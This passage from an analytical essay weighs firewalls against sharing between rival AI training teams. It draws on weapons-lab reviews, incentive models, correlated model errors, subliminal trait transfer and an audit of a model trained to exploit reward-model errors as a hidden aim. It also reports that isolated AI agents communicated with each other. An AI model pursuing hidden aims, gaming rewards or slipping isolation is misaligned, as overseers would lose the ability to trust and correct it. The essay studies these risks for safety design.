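The committee expected the change to cost nothing. But it has a loophole, because a team that spots a fatal flaw in its rival's design might say nothing in private and reveal it in front of the customer. NNSA could close the loophole by refusing to count a criticism against a design unless the critic had raised it in the earlier review or found it only later. A serious flaw would still need attention whenever it came up, even if the late critic earned no credit.

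The chosen warhead would include features from all three laboratories, although Livermore appeared to have the leading role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to develop new hydrogen bomb* (2007). The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* records that the House Appropriations Committee asked for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence, to review the competing designs by the end of March 2007. The report reached Congress in late September, months after the choice.

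Congress then withheld NNSA's funding for the programme, and the administration cancelled it in 2009. Neither laboratory built a prototype, so nobody knows whether the criticism led to a design that would have worked better.

### What managers tell the people who fund them

The reviewers at that meeting and the people they criticized were all competing for work. Teams competing for the same budget may hide bad results even when the rules allow or require them to share those results.

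*Resource Allocation Decisions under Imperfect Evaluation and Organizational Dynamics* (Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak, 2014) presents a mathematical model of this problem. A firm has two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Each manager can put effort into testing his own project, and only he sees the result. He then recommends the project or advises against it. If only one manager recommends his project, and the tests are accurate enough, the firm gives that project all the money. Otherwise it splits the money between the two.

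Some invented numbers show what a manager stands to gain by lying. A good product is worth 10 with full funding and 6 with half, a bad one is worth 1.5 or 1, and a test is right 80% of the time. Take a manager whose test came out badly, while the other manager reports honestly:

| His report | Average value of his product | Average value of the other product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 5.15 | 6.15 |
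| Falsely positive | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

A manager whose pay depends only on his own product will lie, even though lying costs the firm about a sixth of the total value. Both managers will always recommend their own products, so the firm learns nothing from them. A manager will tell the truth only if he also receives a share of the other product's value, and in this example that share must be at least 60% as large as his share of his own product's value.

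Group pay creates a different problem. Suppose each manager receives 10% of the value of both products. If both test and report honestly, the products are worth 7.65 on average. If one skips the test and recommends his own product, they are worth 7.125. The firm loses about 0.5, but his own pay falls by only about 0.05, so he will skip any test that costs him more than that.

Schlapp and colleagues conclude that the firm should tie pay to its overall performance for novel products, which are hard to evaluate, and put more weight on individual success when tests are precise. This is partly because less accurate tests require a larger share for the other product. In the example, that share would have to be at least 74% as large as the share for the manager's own product if the tests were right only 70% of the time, but 38% would be enough if they were right 95% of the time.

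Two drug companies tried opposite reward schemes. GlaxoSmithKline, formed in 2000, divided its drug discovery among six centres and paid large rewards to staff whose centre's compounds advanced, which raised fears of fierce competition between the centres. Wyeth based research bonuses on the whole organization's results, and worried that it was failing to reward exceptional teams.

Money may not be enough to make people candid. In an article from the University of Cambridge, Oraiopoulos says many researchers value finishing their project above any other reward. Some believe in a drug so strongly that they hide its failings without realizing it. After Roche bought Genentech in 2009, it kept the two companies' research separate and let a third group choose the stronger project, but reassured researchers by promising to develop the losing team's plans later. This worked for Alzheimer's drugs.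 In cancer research, which was moving faster, Roche decided it needed to remove some of the firewalls and formed a joint committee of leaders and senior scientists.

### Paying for a warning

The managers in the model report to their employer about different products. It is harder to encourage a team to warn a rival about a flaw in a shared method, because the team that gives the warning may lose the competition as a result.

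Suppose a team has repaired a flaw that its rival probably has too. Warning the rival would lower the team's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, and the chance that the organization releases a flawed product from 10% to 4%. If the winner receives a $100,000 bonus, the warning would cost the team an expected $20,000. The organization could promise each team a second bonus if the released product proves sound. But the warning raises the chance of earning that bonus by only six percentage points, so the bonus would have to exceed $333,000 to make the warning worthwhile. Paying the team a little over $20,000 for the warning itself would be much cheaper.

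Such payments would encourage trivial warnings unless someone checked them, and the rival might deny that it ever had the flaw. A referee who can see both systems could confirm which warnings were useful. In the imagined AI project, the flaw may raise test scores, so the first team might even gain by persuading its rival to remove it, and the rival might suspect a trick.

Where sharing is forbidden, a team that is behind has the most to gain by copying. Individual rewards can make this worse. Schlapp and colleagues cite work by Ederer, who found that individual rewards encourage workers to wait and imitate when they can freely learn each other's best methods. In that setting, only shared rewards gave them a reason to innovate.

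However, Iferd and Schubert also found in German survey data that competition between projects was associated with more efficient innovation when a firm faced strong market competition. Collaboration between departments did better when market competition was weak.

### Firewalls inside drug companies

A firm whose partners compete with each other may have to build firewalls between its own employees, because the partners do not want their secrets to reach a rival. Ramkumar Ranganathan and three colleagues studied the effect in *Knowledge Behind Firewalls*, using the patents of 95 pharmaceutical companies from 1996 to 2007.

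They could not see the firewalls directly, so they measured how closely a company's inventors were connected through patents that named them together. At Sangamo BioSciences, for example, shared patents linked all 18 inventors in 2003. A year later the inventors had split into two groups with no links between them, which suggested that the company had put up a firewall.

The McCombs School of Business' *In Alliances, Information Firewalls Can Backfire* summarizes the results. When competition among a company's partners was 1% higher, the company's inventors were 0.16% less connected. A 1% fall in connection went with a 1.33% fall in the quality of inventions, measured by how often other companies' patents cited them, and a 1.53% fall in how much the company built on its own inventions. Together, these figures imply that 10% more competition among partners would reduce quality by about 2%.

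Companies with stronger bargaining power had better-connected inventors, perhaps because they could refuse their partners' demands for secrecy.

The study is the most direct measurement of how firewalls harm inventors' work, but it has limits. Inventors may stop filing patents together because a project ended or a colleague left, and unsuccessful research could reduce both connections and citations. The firewalls were meant to protect partners' secrets, not to keep two attempts at the same problem different, and they often separated people whose knowledge would have been useful in combination. The study also measured the general quality of a company's inventions, whereas an organization with parallel teams may need only one very good result.

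### How barriers wear away

A barrier that works at first may not last, because people change teams, managers talk to both sides, and colleagues meet at lunch. Two teams of 20 people each form 400 pairs across the barrier. If each pair has a 0.1% chance in any month of passing on forbidden information, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 99%. For two teams of five, it is 26%.

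Some kinds of information also leak more easily than others. People probably talk more readily about a success than about an embarrassing failure, and a casual remark is more likely to reveal that a team has changed its method than to explain why. A leaky firewall can therefore lead teams to converge on similar methods while still blocking useful warnings. Leaders may then do better to open an official channel for sharing failures and concentrate on protecting the designs.

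The weapons laboratories became less independent of each other, partly through deliberate cooperation. By 2015 many staff and managers were moving between laboratories, and NNSA was encouraging Los Alamos and Livermore to share codes and analysis methods. The National Academies reported that some observers worried about the laboratories' independence, and recommended that the directors watch who sits on review panels. A reviewer who helped develop a method at one laboratory is a poor choice to check it at the other.

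Sandia went further by opening a branch at Livermore in 1956 that took pride in designing systems unlike those from its main site in Albuquerque. But the branch depended on Albuquerque's teams for components such as the radar, so a mistake in one of those could affect both sites' warheads. In the 1990s Sandia still relied on the two sites to check each other's work, but by 2015 they were parts of a single programme. The committee advised Sandia to set up competing teams with different approaches again for its most important problems.

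An organization can slow this process by delaying transfers until both teams have fixed their designs and by having managers put technical suggestions in writing, so that somebody can trace an idea that turns up in both teams. It can test for leaks by giving each team a slightly different version of a harmless detail and checking whether either version appears in the other team's documents.

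## Walls and sharing between rival AI training teams

AI companies have mostly reorganized their research teams to work faster or to protect secrets. Google merged its two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said one focused team with Google's computing resources would significantly speed up progress. Meta gathered its AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and cut about 600 jobs there in October. Alexandr Wang, who ran the labs, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

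Companies have restricted access to projects mainly to protect secrets. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, worried about spies, had a policy of "information tenting". Staff developing the reasoning model o1 had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described limiting how many employees know the company's most valuable training discoveries. None of these four companies said it separated people to keep their failures independent, but companies publish little about their internal arrangements, and one of them may do this without saying so.

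*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a closer case, a research system in which groups of AI agents, called labs, compete for computing time. Some agents, the skeptics, try to refute other agents' results and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. The labs present their results to each other only at intervals, so different approaches get tried before everyone learns which one is ahead.

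The first labs studied whether to train a language model by enlarging a smaller one that already has some training. One lab found a small advantage. Another lab that had taken no part in that work rebuilt the whole training process and found an advantage more than twice as large. Several labs that had never communicated with each other then tested the same claim and did not all agree. Working separately exposed a disagreement that shared code might have hidden. However, the labs had all drifted towards enlarging models although nobody had told them to. No outside experts have reviewed the results, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with another way of organizing the agents.

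### Rival teams inside a merged project

A merger of AI companies would turn some of today's competitors into parallel teams. Forethought is very uncertain whether a single Western project would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power and remove outside checks. Competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research. With a single project, fewer independent experts could notice wrongdoing, such as someone training a model to be secretly loyal to one leader. Teams inside the project might still race each other, so a merger could remove the scrutiny of rivals while keeping some of the pressure to cut corners.

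Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Member countries would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, so the project could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

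If the project hired several contractors to build the same thing, they would be parallel teams, but MacAskill does not discuss what they could tell each other. He suggests that the project own the models and other intellectual property, so it could presumably order one contractor to give its work to another. He also suggests that member countries vote on the aims that the developers train the AI to follow. A mistake in those aims would reach every contractor, and firewalls between them could not stop it. Both Forethought papers treat information mainly as something that outsiders might steal.

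### How alike separately trained models already are

Competing companies have different staff and code, so their models give a rough idea of how much variety two teams inside one project could hope for. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

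After allowing for other features, models from the same developer agreed only 2 percentage points more on the first leaderboard and 7 points more on the second. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. Moving a second team to another company would therefore not guarantee that its models fail in very different ways.

Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically depending on the assumed baseline and which models are compared. A firewall cannot help with questions that are hard for every team, but different training data might help if the models learned the same mistake from the same text.

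*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest published correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures need careful interpretation, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 30% chance will have the same large error if it happens. The answers to some questions may also have been in the models' training data.

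Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, avoided the problem of luck by using questions with known answers. Four small models each had to choose between a true and a false statement. The error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Suppose that each system is wrong on 30% of questions. By the earlier correlation formula:

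| Two systems | Questions that both get wrong |
|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 23% |
| Different models | 17% |
| Independent systems | 9% |

Using different models brings less than half the reduction that independence would. But the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make the models look more alike than they are on other tasks.

Begin and colleagues also found that preference training makes copies of a model more alike. In this step, developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or another model rated higher. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at a smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at a larger one. Two rival teams that use the same preference data might lose variety in a similar way, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it compared copies of one model rather than two models with different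 histories.

A project might be able to check in advance how different its two models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair of models' texts shared, after correcting for character frequency. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but their excess agreement was about half that of the pairs with the most. Comparing the texts' meanings did not help, since the pairs with the most and least similar meanings had almost the same excess agreement. The result is a correlation, so it does not show that making two models write differently would make them fail differently.

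### Traits that pass through training data

Two teams whose models differ can make them more alike by exchanging data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on those numbers. After training, the student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. They passed on misalignment in a similar way. The effect largely failed between different families of models.

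*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent ideas with different directions, which would explain why a preference does not pass between them.

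The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, but not when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the opening instructions used in training and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

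Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict both of these papers on important points. They passed on preferences when they adjusted all of a model's weights, and when the models had different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. For each kind of pair, they counted how many students ended with a stronger preference than every "control" student. The control students had learned from numbers generated by a teacher without the preference.

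| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

A preference can therefore pass between unrelated models through numbers, but the effect is usually much weaker. The last column leaves out the students that did not respond.

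Tang and colleagues found stronger transfer between different models with another common kind of training, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this signal was easier to explain than the one in the numbers, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal words even when the text contained none. In a related test, removing those words from the calculation made the effect far weaker. For rival teams, this means that using one team's model to guide the other's training can pass on more than sharing a file of its writing would.

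Reading the data offers little protection against a teacher model passing its preferences to a student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students picked up a preference from a teacher's faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted that preference. The paper suggests that developers may do better to track where data came from and test the model that wrote it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can detect and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at its task, at least in a model with seven billion weights.

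The problem would be harder for rival teams, because they would exchange data to gain something useful from it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studies data that carries both a wanted ability and an unwanted trait, and judges defences by how well they preserve the ability and block the trait. It cites evidence that mixing data from several teachers reduces trait transfer, and that some traits can pass between model families and survive both filtering and paraphrasing.

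Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so they don't show how likely a project is to pass on a dangerous trait. They do suggest that data from another team in the same project could carry more risk than data from another company. Transfer through plain data is strongest between copies of one model, and two teams in one project may well start from the same base model to save money.

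### What each kind of information could carry

The table applies this evidence, and the earlier distinction between warnings and finished products, to seven things one team might send to another. The entries are judgements, because nobody has measured how often each kind of information spreads a fix or an error between rival teams.

| What passes | Fix it could carry | Error it could carry | Can the receiver check it? |
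|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Tells the team where to look for a flaw | A wrong diagnosis, which leads to a needless repair | Usually, by searching its own code and records |
| Evaluation result | Reveals bad behaviour in a situation the team had not tested | False comfort from a poor test | Partly. It can repeat the test, but may not know whether it measures the right thing |
| Safety method | Removes or detects a known fault | Hides the fault instead of removing it | Partly, if it has tests that played no part in developing the method |
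| Training recipe | Corrects a procedure that produces bad behaviour | Makes both models fail on the same cases | It can check ordinary performance, but hardly rare failures |
| Reward signal | Stops rewarding a trick | Rewards the same undetected trick in both models | It can find programming errors, but biased judgements are much harder to spot |
| Data | Supplies examples the model lacked | Wrong labels or a hidden trait | It can find many wrong labels, but few hidden traits |
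| Trained model | Brings every improvement at once | Brings every fault at once, including unknown ones | Only by testing the model, with the same blind spots as the selector |

Incident reports are the best information to share freely, because the receiving team can usually check them. Evaluation results that reveal a failure are nearly as useful. Good results are riskier to share, because the second team may skip a test that it would have designed better.

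Sharing reward signals requires more caution than sharing most other code, because an error in them changes what the model learns to do. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was especially strong when the judge and the other model came from the same company. If both teams use the same grader, it will reward both models for agreeing with its mistakes. A selector that also relies on that grader will count those mistakes as successes.

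A firewall is least effective at keeping the two teams' safety methods different, because both teams may take the same method from published research. Leaders who want the teams to use different methods would have to assign them.

### Examiners who do not know what the builders did

An organization can also put a firewall between the people who build a model and the people who examine it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team gave a model a hidden aim. The team taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned to pursue high scores in general.

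Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the builders had trained it. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. Between them, they searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and studied the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model and did not discover the aim.

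One failure cannot prove that access made the difference, but the result suggests that the barrier should keep examiners from knowing what the builders believe about the model, so that they do not simply look where the builders looked. The examiners should still have the weights, data and code. A firewall that withheld these too would preserve the examiners' independence but make the model's faults harder to find.

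The experiment was easier than a real examination in one respect, because the builders had put the aim there on purpose and left material about it in the training data. An accidental aim might leave no such trace, and examiners who found nothing could not tell whether they had missed it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* proposes an additional method that uses the transfer of traits. Examiners would train a student model on the suspect model's output and question the student instead, in the hope that it picks up a concealed behaviour before the tendency to conceal it.

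### When both teams use the same AI assistant

Rival teams that never speak may still get their ideas from the same AI system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone.

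Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. Agents with the same weights and training are also likely to make related mistakes. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every later project that tries to improve a model's score on that measure will inherit the flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own aims, but that all rely on one unstated assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the risk seems to be 20% at first and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.02%. If there is still a one in ten chance that the shared assumption is false, making all ten papers worthless, the risk is about 2%, roughly eighty times higher.

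The paper argues that a firewall between rival teams may not keep their work independent if both use the same assistant. If both ask it to design their safety tests, it may suggest the same poor test to each. The leaders would then see two teams reach the same conclusion separately and might take this as strong confirmation. The paper does not measure this effect, and human researchers also share assumptions.

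Giving each team a different assistant should help somewhat, though different models still share many errors. An easier remedy is to give copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or specialist. Begin and colleagues found that this reduced the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.60 to 0.44. But changing the instructions made little difference in the programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, so a project should measure the effect on its own work before relying on it.

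The assistants could also breach the firewall directly if they run on the same computers. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

### Known fixes and the cost of keeping teams apart

Withholding a warning about a known danger is hard to defend, and the evidence for separating teams does not require it. Hidden traits pass between models through data and when one model guides another, and a shared grader can spread its mistakes through rewards. A warning that tells a team what to check does not spread traits or mistakes in any of these ways.

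Sharing a finished repair is a harder case, because it may make the two models more alike or hide the flaw in both. The second team could try to devise its own repair first, which might reveal that the first team's was incomplete, but the leaders should set a short time limit. If the second team's model is already in use, even only inside the company, a possible loss of variety later is a poor reason to leave people exposed to a known fault now. In the earlier model of two teams, too, sharing always reduced the risk when both systems were in use.

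Separation also takes more time and computing power. Suppose that pretraining a model takes 80 units of computing power and post-training takes 20. Two teams that start from one base model need 120 units in total, while two that each train their own need 200. But if the teams share a base model, any fault from its pretraining ends up in both final models.

The extra 80 units could make it less likely that both models are seriously flawed. To use invented numbers again, if pretraining introduces a serious flaw with probability 5% and each team's post-training introduces one with probability 15%, both models are flawed 7.1% of the time with a common base, and 3.7% of the time with separate bases if all the flaws arise independently. The actual benefit would be smaller, because separate bases would probably learn from much of the same text. The money might also be better spent elsewhere, and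 a project that fears a competitor may not have the months needed to train a second base model.

### An arrangement for two teams

The following rules are an inference from this evidence and from the earlier experiments. No organization is known to have tested them together.

1. Each team reports a dangerous flaw immediately to a referee who can see both teams' work, and she tells the other team how to check for it.
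2. The other team tries to make its own repair. If it has none by a fixed date, or if its model is already in use, it receives the first team's repair and a record of where it came from.
3. The teams use different reward models and preference data. They do not exchange trained models or data that a model wrote, and they start from different base models if the project can afford it.
4. Examiners from outside both teams receive the weights, data and code of both models. They write down their findings before they read the builders' own assessment.
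5. The people who design the selector's final tests use an AI assistant that neither team has used, or none.
6. The teams show each other their designs only on fixed dates, and the leaders assign them different methods if they have begun to converge.

The rule for examiners has the most direct support, because the auditing experiment tested something close to it. The ban on exchanging data and models rests mainly on evidence from small models with harmless preferences. It may be stricter than necessary, and a reliable way to detect hidden traits would justify relaxing it. The delay before a team receives a repair is the most doubtful part, since nobody has compared two independently devised repairs with one that both teams share.

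A project's leaders could reasonably reject all this and spend the money on one team and more examiners. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, and two teams in one project would also share managers and many data sources. In the earlier two-team example, each system had a serious flaw with probability 0.2. If flaws were as strongly correlated as the errors that Begin and colleagues measured between different models, both systems would be flawed 10.4% of the time, and even a selector who always recognized a sound system would release a flawed one that often. A selector who picked correctly four times in five when only one system was sound would release a flawed system 14.2% of the time.

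Suppose instead that the organization spent the second team's budget on examiners who found and repaired half of the serious flaws in a single system. The risk would be 10%, with no firewall to maintain and no repairs delayed. Whether two teams are better therefore depends on how strongly the serious flaws in their systems are correlated and on how many more flaws extra examiners would catch. The published correlations come from quiz questions and forecasts, and nobody seems to have measured either quantity for two teams training models inside one organization.
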